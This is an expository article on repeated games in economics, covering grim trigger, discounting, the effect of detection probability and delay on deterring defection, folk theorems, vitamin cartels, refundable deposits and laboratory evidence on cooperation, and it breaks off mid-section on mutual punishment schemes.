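# How patient players deter deviations in repeated games, and why it matters that deviations are observed

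## Repeated games, patience and what opponents see

A repeated game is the standard economic model of a long-run relationship. The same players face the same decision every period, remember at least some of what has happened, and can reward or punish each other for it. Economists use the model to study firms that keep prices high without a written agreement, suppliers and customers who rely on each other's word, and governments that need the public to believe their promises. Biologists use it to study animals that return favours. In all these cases, a player who deviates from the expected behaviour tends to gain at once and lose later, if the others notice and respond. For the later loss to deter deviations, players must be patient, have enough information about what the others did, and find it worthwhile to carry out the punishments they threaten (Wolitzky 2024, *Repeated Games with Public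 Monitoring*).

### The stage game

The stage game is the one-period game that the players repeat. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, −1 | 0, 0 |

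A lone defector earns 1+g and a lone cooperator earns −l, where g is the extra payoff from exploiting a cooperator and l is the loss from being the only one who cooperates. Here g = 0.5 and l = 1. The name "prisoner's dilemma" comes from a story that *Non-Cooperative Games* (Manea, 2017) tells with almost the same payoffs. Police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each can stay silent (cooperate with the accomplice) or testify (defect).

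If the players meet only once, defection is the better choice whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator it gives 1.5 instead of 1, and against a defector it gives 0 instead of −1. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In every outcome except mutual defection, at least one player is cooperating and would do better by switching, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Randomising does not create another one, since any chance of cooperating lowers a player's own payoff. Both players therefore get 0, although mutual cooperation would give each of them 1.

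The payoff numbers must represent everything the players care about. If they were only sums of money, a player who cared about the other's income might sensibly cooperate. This point appears in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the scientific background to that year's economics prize.

### Histories, strategies and the discount factor

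In a repeated game, the same two players meet again and again. A history is the list of everything both have done so far, and a strategy is a complete plan that fixes an action after every possible history, including histories that the plan itself would never produce. Under the strategy called grim trigger, for example, a player cooperates until a defection is observed, then defects forever. Even over three periods, a player has to plan for 21 histories (one at the start, four after the first period and sixteen after the second), so there are more than two million possible strategies.

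To compare plans, a player needs a way of adding up payoffs that arrive at different times. The usual method is to weight each period's payoff by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every period of delay. If u_t is the payoff in period t, the discounted average payoff is

(1−δ) Σ δ^(t−1) u_t, summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

The factor (1−δ) keeps the average on the same scale as the stage-game payoffs, so a player who earns 1 in every period has an average of 1. With δ = 0.9, the first period has a tenth of the total weight and the first seven together have a little over half. A player is patient when δ is close to 1.

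Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, explains that δ can measure impatience or the chance that there is a next period. When both apply, they multiply, so someone who values next month's payoff at 0.95 of this month's and thinks the relationship has a 0.9 chance of lasting until then has δ = 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Because δ can be a chance of continuing, experimenters can study infinitely repeated games in a laboratory. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó had subjects play prisoner's dilemmas with a random rule for whether play continued.

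The random ending matters because threats fail when players know which period is last. Rubinstein (1979) explains why in *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion*. Nothing follows the last period, so players treat it as a single game and defect. Since they will defect then whatever happens earlier, threats cannot deter them from defecting in the period before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. Rubinstein conceded that an infinite horizon is unrealistic but defended it as an approximation.

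People do seem to cooperate in long games with a known end, as Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) acknowledged in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. One explanation is that players are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs, and even a slight chance of facing someone who would retaliate can sustain cooperation until near the end.

### Equilibrium when threats have to be credible

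The definition of Nash equilibrium carries over to the repeated game, but it allows threats that nobody would want to carry out. Aumann (2005) gives an example in *War and Peace*. Each year Rowena divides some money, either evenly, with 10 for each player, or greedily, with 100 for Rowena and 1 for Colin. At the same time, Colin either acquiesces or punishes, and punishment leaves both with nothing. If they play only once, Rowena divides greedily and Colin acquiesces.

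If the game goes on forever, Colin can threaten to punish Rowena in every later year if she is greedy even once. By being greedy, she gains 90 today but loses 10 a year from next year on. At δ = 0.9, those losses are worth exactly 90 today, and if Rowena is any less patient, the threat fails. (δ measures Rowena's own patience, which need not match a bank's interest rate.) If her δ is at least 0.9, an even division every year backed by this threat is a Nash equilibrium. But if Rowena is greedy once and then goes back to dividing evenly, Colin loses 10 in every further year of punishment and would rather stop.

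A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out, because its strategies must be best replies to each other after every possible history, including those that arise only when somebody has broken the plan. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it is always a subgame-perfect equilibrium for both players to defect in every period, whatever has happened before.

By the one-shot deviation principle, strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when no player, after any history, can gain by departing from their strategy once and then returning to it. This makes an equilibrium much easier to check, because the definition also covers departures in any combination of infinitely many periods.

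Ali gives the reasoning in two steps. First, discounting makes payoffs in the distant future worth almost nothing, so if a complicated deviation is profitable, a version of it that stops after finitely many periods is profitable too. The second step starts from the last period in which this shorter version differs from the plan. If deviating there raises the player's payoff from that point on, it is a profitable single deviation. If not, the player can drop it without lowering their payoff, and the same test applies to the deviation before it. Because the shorter version is profitable overall, this process must eventually find a profitable single deviation.

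The words "after any history" matter, as an exercise in Ali's notes illustrates. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action. In the game above with δ = 0.3, a player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to it earns 1.5, −1, 1.5, −1 and so on. The discounted average is about 0.92, less than the 1 earned by steady cooperation. Defecting forever earns 1.5 once and then nothing, an average of 1.05, which beats cooperation. There is a profitable single deviation, but it occurs after a history that cooperative play never reaches. Just after a lone defection, tit-for-tat requires the defector to cooperate and take the −1, and the defector does better by defecting again.

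### What opponents can force on a player

The harshest punishment opponents can impose on a player is to hold them to their minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the opponents can force when they choose their actions first and the player then makes the best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an opponent's harshest action is to defect, and the best reply is to defect as well, so the minmax payoff is 0. No equilibrium of the repeated game can give a player less than their minmax payoff, since the player can always make the best reply in every period.

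In this game the minmax payoff equals the payoff in the one-shot equilibrium, but the two often differ. Firms that compete by choosing how much to produce make some profit in the one-shot equilibrium, but they can punish a rival by producing so much that profits fall to zero. Opponents may also punish by randomising. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 if the two coins match and loses 1 otherwise. That player can always win if the opponent's choice is known in advance, but averages 0 if the opponent tosses a fair coin.

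A pair of payoffs is feasible if it is a weighted average of the pairs in the table. Players can reach such averages by switching between outcomes over time. If both cooperate in three periods out of every four and Row defects alone in the fourth, patient players average about 1.125 for Row and 0.5 for Column. A payoff is individually rational if it exceeds the player's minmax payoff, which is 0 here.

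The payoffs that meet both conditions form a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (1.25, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1.25), excluding the edges where one player gets 0. The region includes full cooperation, lopsided outcomes such as (1.125, 0.5), and wasteful ones such as (0.1, 0.1), where both players cooperate in one period out of ten and defect in the rest. A folk theorem is a result that every feasible, individually rational payoff vector is an equilibrium payoff of the repeated game when players are patient enough.

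### What players see

So far, each player has known exactly what the other did, which economists call perfect monitoring. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road come close to this. Each shows its price on a large sign, so if one cuts its price, the other knows within the hour.

Under public monitoring, everyone sees the same noisy signal of the actions but not the actions themselves. Wolitzky's example is a group of firms that each decide how much to produce and then observe the common market price. A low price may mean that a firm overproduced or that demand was weak. The firms cannot be sure which, but they all see the same price, so they can at least agree on when to start a punishment.

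Under private monitoring, each player sees a separate signal. In the standard example, secret price cutting, a firm cannot see its rivals' discounts and has only its own sales to go by (Kandori and Matsushima 1998, *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*). A firm that loses customers may suspect cheating while its rivals do not know anything is wrong. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori 2001) attributes the difficulty of these games to this lack of common information.

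### From folklore to theorem

The folk theorem got its name because game theorists in the 1950s already believed it and nobody could be credited with it. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discussed it in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, and Thomas Schelling had written a year earlier that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy valuable future agreements. According to Sorin (2023), in *Aumann and Game Theory*, Robert Aumann first formally defined the infinitely repeated game in 1959. Aumann's theorem concerned groups of players who deviate together, and the folk theorem for Nash equilibrium is the special case in which each group has one member.

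Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, made the threat of punishment credible by having players answer any deviation with the one-shot equilibrium forever after. This works with discounting, but it supports only outcomes that everyone prefers to that equilibrium. The restriction loses nothing in the prisoner's dilemma above, because the one-shot equilibrium already gives each player the minmax payoff. The quantity-setting firms earn more than the minmax in their one-shot equilibrium, so the restriction rules out many outcomes for them.

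In 1976 Aumann and Lloyd Shapley proved the full result for subgame-perfect equilibrium, and Rubinstein independently proved a similar one. Neither paper was published until 1994. Both papers assume that players do not discount future payoffs and judge a stream of payoffs by its long-run average, so they are indifferent to anything that happens in a finite stretch of time, however long.

Fudenberg and Maskin showed in 1986 that with two players, the result always still holds when δ is close to 1 but below it. With three or more players it can fail in rather special games, and they gave a condition on the payoffs that rules this out.

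These theorems all assume that players see one another's past actions, and let players be as patient as the proof requires. Actual players may be less patient, and often see past actions imperfectly. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, treats how discounting, monitoring and the stage game jointly determine the prospects for cooperation as a separate topic beyond the folk theorem. For a player tempted to deviate, the question is when the prospect of being seen and punished outweighs the gain.

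## When a future loss outweighs a present gain

Suppose two players use grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, and each sees the other's action at the end of every period. While both cooperate, each earns 1 per period. A player who defects earns 1+g once and 0 in every later period, because both players defect from then on. Compared with cooperating, the defector gains g now and loses 1 in every later period.

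The first of those losses has weight δ, the second δ², the third δ³, and together they come to δ/(1−δ). Defecting does not pay as long as

g ≤ δ/(1−δ), which is the same as δ ≥ g/(1+g).

With a gain of g = 0.5, the threshold for δ is 1/3. At δ = 0.9, the future losses add up to 9, which is eighteen times the gain. If δ is the probability that play continues after each period, δ/(1−δ) is also the average number of periods remaining, so players at the threshold expect only half a period more.

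Below the threshold, no other punishment would deter a departure from steady cooperation either, because permanent defection already holds the defector to 0, the minmax payoff. The loss l from being the lone cooperator does not appear in the condition because a player deciding whether to defect assumes the opponent will cooperate. Laboratory subjects cannot assume this, and l matters a good deal to them.

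Grim trigger also has to respond to a player's own defections. Ray (2006), in *Repeated Games*, distinguishes a version that reacts only to the opponent's defections from one that reacts to anybody's. Under the first, a player who has just defected must return to cooperating while the opponent punishes, and so earns −1 in the next period. Defecting again would earn 0, so this version is not subgame perfect. Under the second, both players defect after any defection, and neither gains by deviating because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

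### A defection that opponents may miss

Now suppose that a defection produces a visible sign only with probability q. If the sign appears, both players see it at once and defect from the next period on. Otherwise, play continues as if no one had defected. The sign never appears when both players cooperate (a later section covers false alarms). Suppose also that the players learn their payoffs only when the game is over, so that a player's own payoff doesn't reveal the other's defection.

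The defector still gains g now, but the loss of δ/(1−δ) follows only with probability q. Cooperation holds if

g ≤ qδ/(1−δ), which is the same as δ ≥ g/(g+q).

For g = 0.5, the thresholds are as follows.

| Detection probability q | Lowest δ that deters defection | Average number of periods still to come at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 50 |

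The last column is simply g/q. If detection becomes ten times less likely, the players need ten times as long a future.

A player who got away with one defection could try another, so it is worth checking whether a habitual defector does better than a one-time defector. Let W be the value of defecting in every period until the sign appears. The player earns 1+g now and, with probability 1−q, is in the same position next period, so

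W = 1 + g + δ(1−q)W, which gives W = (1+g)/(1−δ+δq).

Steady cooperation is worth 1/(1−δ). It is at least as good as W when 1−δ+δq ≥ (1+g)(1−δ), which simplifies to g(1−δ) ≤ qδ, the condition above. The two conditions agree because a player whose defection goes unnoticed faces the same choice in the next period, with the same gain and the same risk, so if defecting once is not worthwhile, defecting again is not either.

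### A defection that opponents see late

Detection can also be certain but slow. Suppose that a defection stays hidden for L periods, counting the one in which it happens, so that L = 1 is the case of immediate observation. The first defection makes the punishment certain, and further defections before it arrives cost nothing extra. The defector therefore does best to defect in all L periods, earning 1+g in each and 0 afterwards. As a discounted average this is (1+g)(1−δ^L), compared with 1 from cooperating, so cooperation holds if

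δ^L ≥ g/(1+g).

With g = 0.5 and L = 5, the threshold is the fifth root of 1/3, about 0.80. With L = 10 it is about 0.90.

For L = 5, a discount factor high enough to deter a single defection may not deter repeated ones. A single defection gains 0.5 but loses the gains from cooperation from the sixth period on, so it stops being profitable at about δ = 0.69. Defecting five times in a row is still profitable between 0.69 and 0.80. The one-shot deviation principle still works if it is applied after every history, including those with a hidden defection. Immediately after a hidden defection, returning to cooperation is not a best reply, so a plan that prescribes it is not an equilibrium plan.

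Steady defection is harder to deter when detection is certain after ten periods than when it has a one-in-ten chance of happening each period, even though the defector lasts ten periods on average in both cases. The fixed delay requires δ of about 0.90, while the one-in-ten chance requires 0.83. When detection is random, punishment sometimes starts after only a period or two, and discounting gives those early losses enough weight to more than make up for the times when the defector lasts much longer than ten periods.

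For any fixed delay L, δ^L approaches 1 as δ does, so a delayed punishment can still deter players who are patient enough. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) extends the folk theorem to this setting, with finite delays that can differ between pairs of players. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, allow the lag to be random and some information never to arrive. They also obtain a folk theorem, using strategies in which players wait before responding to what they have learned.

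### Other games, and a test on cartels

The same calculation works outside the prisoner's dilemma. Let M be the most that a player can gain in one period by deviating, and D the amount that a punished player loses in every later period. If opponents detect a deviation with probability q, they deter it when

M ≤ qDδ/(1−δ), which is the same as δ ≥ M/(M+qD).

The condition depends only on the ratio of M to qD, so rescaling all payoffs doesn't change it. If M is an upper bound on the gain and D a lower bound on the loss, the condition is still sufficient to deter deviations, but less patience might be enough.

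Ray applies the perfect-observation version to firms that sell the same product at the same unit cost and have agreed on a high price. The firms split the market equally, and any firm that slightly undercuts the others takes all of it for one period. A price war then brings profits to zero. If the whole market yields a profit of 1 per period, each of n firms earns 1/n. An undercutting firm gains 1−1/n and then loses 1/n per period, so the discount factor δ has to be at least 1−1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten. The size of the agreed price does not matter (up to the monopoly price), because raising it increases the gain from undercutting and the later loss in the same proportion.

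The vitamin cartels of the 1990s offer a rough test of the inequality. *Measuring the Incentive to Collude* (Igami and Sugaya, 2022) uses data and evidence from American courts and European agencies to estimate whether their members stood to gain by continuing to collude. Members of the vitamin C cartel probably no longer did by 1995, when it collapsed. For vitamins A and E and beta carotene, the incentive was clearly positive until the authorities prosecuted those cartels in 1999. Stanford GSB's general-audience account of the study, *Collusion Course*, attributes the vitamin C collapse to new producers entering the market while demand fell. The cartel might have survived either one alone. Both reduce D, the future profit that a cheating firm gives up, and entry also raises the number of firms that must keep to the agreement. Four cartels are a small sample, but each lasted or collapsed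 in line with the inequality.

### Patience against detectability

In the condition M ≤ qDδ/(1−δ), the factor δ/(1−δ) grows without limit as δ approaches 1. So any fixed chance of detection q above zero, even one in a million, can deter players who are patient enough. If q is zero, the right-hand side is zero at every δ, and no amount of patience deters a deviation.

When players are very patient and deviations are almost undetectable, whether cooperation is possible depends on which quantity goes to its limit first. If q is fixed at 0.001, cooperation becomes possible in the running example once δ rises past about 0.998. If δ is fixed at 0.99, cooperation becomes impossible once q falls below about 0.005. When both change together, cooperation requires q/(1−δ) to stay above roughly M/D.

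This matters when players start to act more often. Suppose two firms switch from setting prices monthly to setting them daily. δ is closer to 1 for a day than for a month, which on its own would make cooperation easier. But if a secret discount is only a thirtieth as likely to come to light in a day as in a month, q shrinks about as much as 1−δ, and cooperation is about as hard to sustain as before.

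Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a much more general version of this trade-off. They measure how detectable a deviation is by how much it changes the probabilities of the signals that players receive. If detectability is small enough relative to 1−δ, equilibrium play is nearly the same as in a one-shot game, in the sense that on average no player passes up more than a trivial one-period gain. This is true whether the signals are public or private, and even if a neutral mediator collects all of them and advises the players. If detectability is large relative to 1−δ, and the signals are public and include a separate, independent signal about each player, the players can reach any payoffs that all of them prefer to a one-shot equilibrium. The theorems require every signal to be possible whatever the players do, so they don't cover detection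 without false alarms, but in that case the trade-off can be read directly from the inequality.

### When players know which period is last

All the thresholds so far assume that there is always a next period in which players can lose something. If players know which period is last, they face no future loss in that period, and by Rubinstein's argument cooperation then unravels back to the first period, however patient they are.

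Fear of losing tomorrow's cooperative payoff can't deter defection in the next-to-last period, because the players won't cooperate in the last period anyway. If they would, defecting would lose a player 1 tomorrow, which is worth 0.9 today with δ = 0.9 and so outweighs the 0.5 gained by defecting. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, trace this argument to John Nash. Merrill Flood quoted Nash's private letters on it in 1952, in a report on an informal 100-period experiment that was apparently the first published description of the prisoner's dilemma.

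The unravelling depends on the one-shot game having only one equilibrium. Ray gives an example of a game played twice, where a third action gives the one-shot game two equilibria, a good one that pays 4 each and a bad one that pays 1 each. Mutual cooperation pays 5 each, and the best deviation from it pays 6. The players cooperate in the first period, then play the good equilibrium if both cooperated and the bad one if not. A deviator gains 1 now and loses 3 in the second period, so the plan works if δ is at least 1/3. The threat is believable even though the players know the game is about to end, because both second-period outcomes are equilibria.

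### Refundable deposits

The prisoner's dilemma has no second equilibrium to use in this way, but the players can give themselves something to lose by depositing money. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) adds a neutral intermediary to a repeated game with a known end. In every period, after seeing what everyone did, each player can deposit a fixed sum with the intermediary. At the end, the intermediary returns everyone's deposits except those of the first player to deviate, either by taking the wrong action or by not paying. After any deviation, the players also stop paying and revert to the one-shot equilibrium that is worst for the deviator.

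Two periods are enough to show how this works in the running example. Suppose δ = 0.9 and each player deposits 0.5 after the first period and gets it back after the second.

- In the second period, a cooperator earns 1 and recovers 0.5. A defector earns 1.5 and forfeits the deposit. The two come out equal, so defecting gains nothing, and a slightly larger deposit would make it strictly worse.
- In the first period, a player who cooperates and pays expects 1 − 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.85. A player who defects gets 1.5 and then nothing.
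- A player who cooperates in the first period but keeps the 0.5 gets 1 and then nothing, so paying is also in the player's own interest.

The deposit earns no interest, so it costs each player 0.05 in present value. With deposits, each player gets a total of 1.85, compared with 0 without them. This two-period arrangement fails if δ is below 2/3, because defecting in the first period, which pays 1.5 immediately, is worth more than cooperating and paying the deposit.

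The general theorem covers any finite stage game with any number of players. It applies to any sequence of actions that players could sustain in the infinitely repeated game, with some margin, by threatening a permanent return to a one-shot equilibrium. If the finitely repeated game is long enough, a suitable set of deposits sustains the same actions right up to the last period. The proof uses a small, constant deposit. The present value of all the payments stays below a fixed bound however long the game lasts, but the amount held by the intermediary keeps growing, so players in a long game can build up a large stake at little cost. Collecting the money as late as the incentives allow is cheaper still.

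For the prisoner's dilemma, Salizzoni and colleagues show that the deposit must be at least as large as the gain from defecting in the last period, whatever the discount factor and the length of the game. They also calculated the shortest game in which deposits can sustain cooperation, using the payoffs from several well-known studies, and for most of them it was two or three periods. Deposits don't help players who are too impatient to cooperate in the infinitely repeated game, however many periods they play.

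The deposit scheme depends on the intermediary seeing every action, holding the money and keeping to the refund rule it announced before play began. If it caught a defection only with probability q, the stake in the final period would have to be at least g/q, by the earlier argument about detection probabilities. At q = 0.1 the stake would have to be at least 5, which is five times the per-period payoff from cooperating. Deposits do not help if nobody can observe the actions.

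### What people do in the laboratory

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) tested how behaviour changes with δ by having 266 New York University students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas that ended at random. Each student played between 23 and 77 of these repeated games, with a new randomly chosen partner for each one. A lone defector earned 50 points, a lone cooperator 12, and two defectors 25 each. The payoff R for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48, and the chance δ of continuing was 1/2 or 3/4. Each student faced only one of the six combinations.

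In the general formula, M is 50−R and D is R−25, so the thresholds for δ are 0.72, 0.40 and 0.08. Cooperation is an equilibrium in every treatment except the one with R = 32 and δ = 1/2. The table compares these thresholds with the share of students who cooperated in the first period of a game, averaged over all games.

| δ | R | Lowest δ for cooperation in equilibrium | Chance of a cooperative partner that makes cooperating worthwhile | Students who cooperated in the first period |
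|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 0.72 | none is high enough | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 85% |

Where cooperation was not an equilibrium, students learned to defect, as the theory predicts. In games that began within the first ten periods of a session, 29% of students cooperated at the start, compared with only about 6% in games that began after 110 periods. In the five treatments where cooperation was an equilibrium, initial cooperation rose only from 39% to 50%, and eight of the fifteen sessions ended with less cooperation than they began with. With R = 40 and δ = 1/2, fewer than one in five students cooperated, even though δ was above the threshold of 0.40.

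The fourth column of the table helps to explain this. The threshold g/(1+g) applies when the other player is certain to cooperate, but a student meeting a stranger has to guess. Suppose the stranger plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. Compared with always defecting, grim trigger earns the student 1/(1−δ) − (1+g) more with probability p and l less with probability 1−p. In the running example at δ = 0.4, just above the threshold of 1/3, starting with cooperation is worthwhile only if p is at least 0.86. At δ = 0.9, p need only be about 0.11.

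When cooperating pays even if p is just one half, economists call cooperation risk dominant. That requires

δ ≥ (g+l)/(1+g+l),

which is 0.6 in the running example. In the experiment, initial cooperation rose from 47% to 71% in the treatments that met this stricter condition, and fell from 31% to 22% in those where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant. Even the stricter condition guaranteed nothing, since cooperation fell in three of the nine sessions that met it. Only with R = 48 and δ = 3/4 did every session reach a high level.

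The students don't seem to have used grim trigger much either. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated which of six strategies best described play late in the sessions, and tit-for-tat and always defecting accounted for about 80% of the data. This does not affect the thresholds for risk dominance, because tit-for-tat and grim trigger play the same way against someone who always defects.

Results from one laboratory and one set of payoffs could be unrepresentative, so Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) pooled data from 15 papers in a survey for the *Journal of Economic Literature*. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* covers 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices, all from experiments in which players saw each other's actions perfectly. By their seventh repeated game, 49% of subjects started by cooperating where cooperation was an equilibrium, and 14% where it was not. Dal Bó and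 Fréchette had co-written the papers that supplied 73% of the subjects, but they report that the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

The pooled data also explained why Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan, who introduced the random ending, found only a weak effect of patience in 1978. In their experiment, cooperation rose from 19% to 36% as the chance of continuing went from 0.105 to 0.895. Their subjects played just one repeated game per treatment, and people need some experience to respond to a long future. Fitting the newer data to the same payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that this change in δ adds 13 percentage points to cooperation in a subject's first game, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth.

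A high l kept cooperation down in the pooled data too, as the argument about strangers would suggest. In one treatment with δ = 0.75, g = 1 and l = 8, cooperation stayed very low even though the equilibrium threshold for δ was only 0.5. A player who cooperated with a defector in that treatment lost eight times the gain from a period of mutual cooperation.

The known-end problem also appears in experiments, though less cleanly than in theory. Dal Bó compared games of a fixed length with games that ended at random but had the same average length, and found significantly more cooperation when the ending was random. Experiments with trust games gave the same result once subjects had enough practice. An experiment on contributions to a public good did not find higher contributions under a random ending, but contributions fell more steeply between the first and last periods when the end was known.

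In theory, the chance of continuing and impatience are interchangeable, but people apparently do not treat them that way. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) produced the same δ in different ways and found that subjects defected more and used grim trigger less when they expected the interaction to last longer, even though the discount rate was the same. A laboratory threshold for one kind of δ may therefore not apply exactly to another.

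Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's later paper, *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, re-analysed the repeated games in the survey together with newer experiments, for a total of 161 sessions and 232,298 choices. Overall cooperation averaged 10.5% where δ was below the equilibrium threshold, 18.6% where it was between that and the risk-dominance threshold, and 53.6% where it was above both. On average, cooperation therefore rose much more when δ crossed the risk-dominance threshold than when it crossed the equilibrium threshold.

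They then used a simple learning model to predict a session's cooperation rate before seeing any of its data. Simulated players decide whether to cooperate in the first period of each new game, and become more likely to repeat whichever choice earned them more in earlier games. After the first period, they respond in a fixed way to what happened in the previous period. Real subjects behaved similarly, cooperating 97% of the time after mutual cooperation, 5% after mutual defection, and about a third of the time when only one player had cooperated. The model predicted cooperation at least as well as more complicated machine-learning methods. By the last game of a session, learning accounted for about 88% of the variation between treatments in the model's predicted first-period cooperation, and the direct effect of the payoffs and δ accounted for the rest.

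An example with g = l = 2 and δ = 0.8 shows how this can split a group. The game is exactly at the risk-dominance threshold, and a new player cooperates in the first period 43% of the time. If the first game lasts five periods and both players cooperate throughout, the player's chance of cooperating at the start of the next game rises to 66%. If the player instead defects against a cooperator, and both defect from then on, it falls to 31%. Two people with the same tendencies can behave quite differently because of whom they happened to meet first.

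Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated sessions of 10,000 repeated games with the discount factor δ only moderately above the risk-dominance threshold. Even after that much experience, 90% of the sessions had cooperation rates between 0% and 79%.

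## Which outcomes can be enforced and why opponents punish

The inequality in the previous section assumes that opponents will impose the loss D on a deviator. Whether they do depends on what they lose by punishing and what happens to them if they refuse. The harshest punishment they would carry out determines which outcomes players can enforce. Throughout this section, all players see all past actions.

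### Returning to a one-shot equilibrium

Friedman's theorem uses the simplest credible punishment, a permanent return to a one-shot equilibrium. Nobody gains by departing from it, because each player is already playing a best reply and nothing they do will change later play. The threat can enforce any agreed pattern of play that gives every player a higher payoff than that equilibrium, provided δ is close enough to 1.

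The agreed pattern can favor one player. In the running example, suppose a public random draw at the start of each period determines what the players should do. In 60% of periods both cooperate, and in the other 40% player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates. Player 1 averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2, and player 2 averages 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. If either player deviates from the action the draw selects, both defect forever.

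Player 2 is most tempted to defect in the periods when player 1 exploits it. Defecting then gives player 2 a payoff of 0 instead of −1, a gain of 1, but lowers its payoff by an average of 0.2 in every later period. With M = 1 and D = 0.2, the formula δ ≥ M/(M+D) gives δ ≥ 5/6, whereas equal cooperation requires only δ ≥ 1/3. The loss l matters this time because player 2 has to cooperate knowing that player 1 will defect. Player 1 would comply at any δ above about 0.29.

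| Agreed pattern | Average payoffs | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 1, 1 | 0.33 |
| Player 1 exploits player 2 in 20% of periods | 1.1, 0.6 | 0.63 |
| Player 1 exploits player 2 in 40% of periods | 1.2, 0.2 | 0.83 |
| Both cooperate in 10% of periods and otherwise defect | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.83 |
| Both always defect | 0, 0 | any |

The wasteful pattern in the fourth row takes as much patience to sustain as the very lopsided one, because a player who defects when both should cooperate gains 0.5 and then loses only 0.1 per period. Patient players can still get stuck in it, since a player who tries to cooperate more often gets −1 and triggers permanent defection.

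The order of play also matters. At δ = 0.6, player 1 could exploit player 2 in the first period, and both could then cooperate forever. The discounted averages are again 1.2 and 0.2, and player 2 would accept because refusing gives 0. This needs less patience than the random draw because player 2 makes the whole concession at the start.

Friedman's punishment is less useful when the one-shot equilibrium is fairly good. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, use an example with two firms that have no production costs and face a price of 2 minus their total output. In the one-shot equilibrium, each firm produces 2/3 and earns 4/9. Suppose the firms instead agree that one will produce 1 and the other 1/2, so that they earn 1/2 and 1/4. The smaller firm would earn more in the one-shot equilibrium, so the threat of returning to it cannot hold that firm to the agreement,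 even though the agreement gives it more than its minmax payoff of 0.

### When punishing costs more than being punished

A harsher threat is to hold a deviator to the minmax payoff forever. This threat lets patient players support any feasible, individually rational payoffs in a Nash equilibrium, but they may not want to carry it out. In the quantity game, for example, a firm that floods the market to ruin its rival also earns nothing.

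Aumann, Shapley and Rubinstein showed how to give opponents a reason to punish when players do not discount future payoffs. The players punish a deviator for a limited time, punish anyone who refuses to take part, punish anyone who refuses to punish the refuser, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin showed in 1986 that this can break down with discounting, using an example in which each player either helps or harms.

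| | Column helps | Column harms |
|---|---|---|
| **Row helps** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **Row harms** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Each player does better by helping than by harming, whatever the other player does. The minmax payoff is 0, which a player gets by helping while the other harms. Suppose a public draw has both players help in 55% of periods and harm in the other 45%, so that each averages 0.1. This exceeds the minmax payoff, so a folk theorem has to cover it. Friedman's punishment can't enforce it, because in the only one-shot equilibrium both players help and earn 1, more than the 0.1 they average under the draw.

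A player who helps when both should harm gets 0 instead of −1, a gain of 1. During the punishment this player gets 0 per period instead of 0.1, so without discounting the punishment has to last more than ten periods, say 11. The punisher gets −2 in each of those periods and will accept this only under the threat of being punished for about 240 periods. Whoever carries out that longer punishment would in turn do so only under a threat of about 5,000 periods. Each threatened punishment must be about 21 times as long as the one it enforces.

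Players who do not discount can always be threatened with a longer punishment. With discounting, even an endless punishment lowers a player's payoff by only a limited amount. At δ = 0.999, the threat of getting 0 forever would not make anyone punish for more than 48 periods. Deviators must be punished for 11 periods, which is feasible, but anyone who refuses to punish them must be punished for 274, which nobody would do. At δ = 0.9999 the limit rises to 487 periods, but the scheme fails at the next level, the punishment of those who refuse to punish a reluctant punisher. However patient the players are, if they discount at all, the required punishments eventually exceed the limit.

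### Two players who punish each other at once

In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players, after any deviation both players minmax each other for a fixed number of periods and then return to the agreed pattern. If either deviates during the punishment, the punishment starts again.

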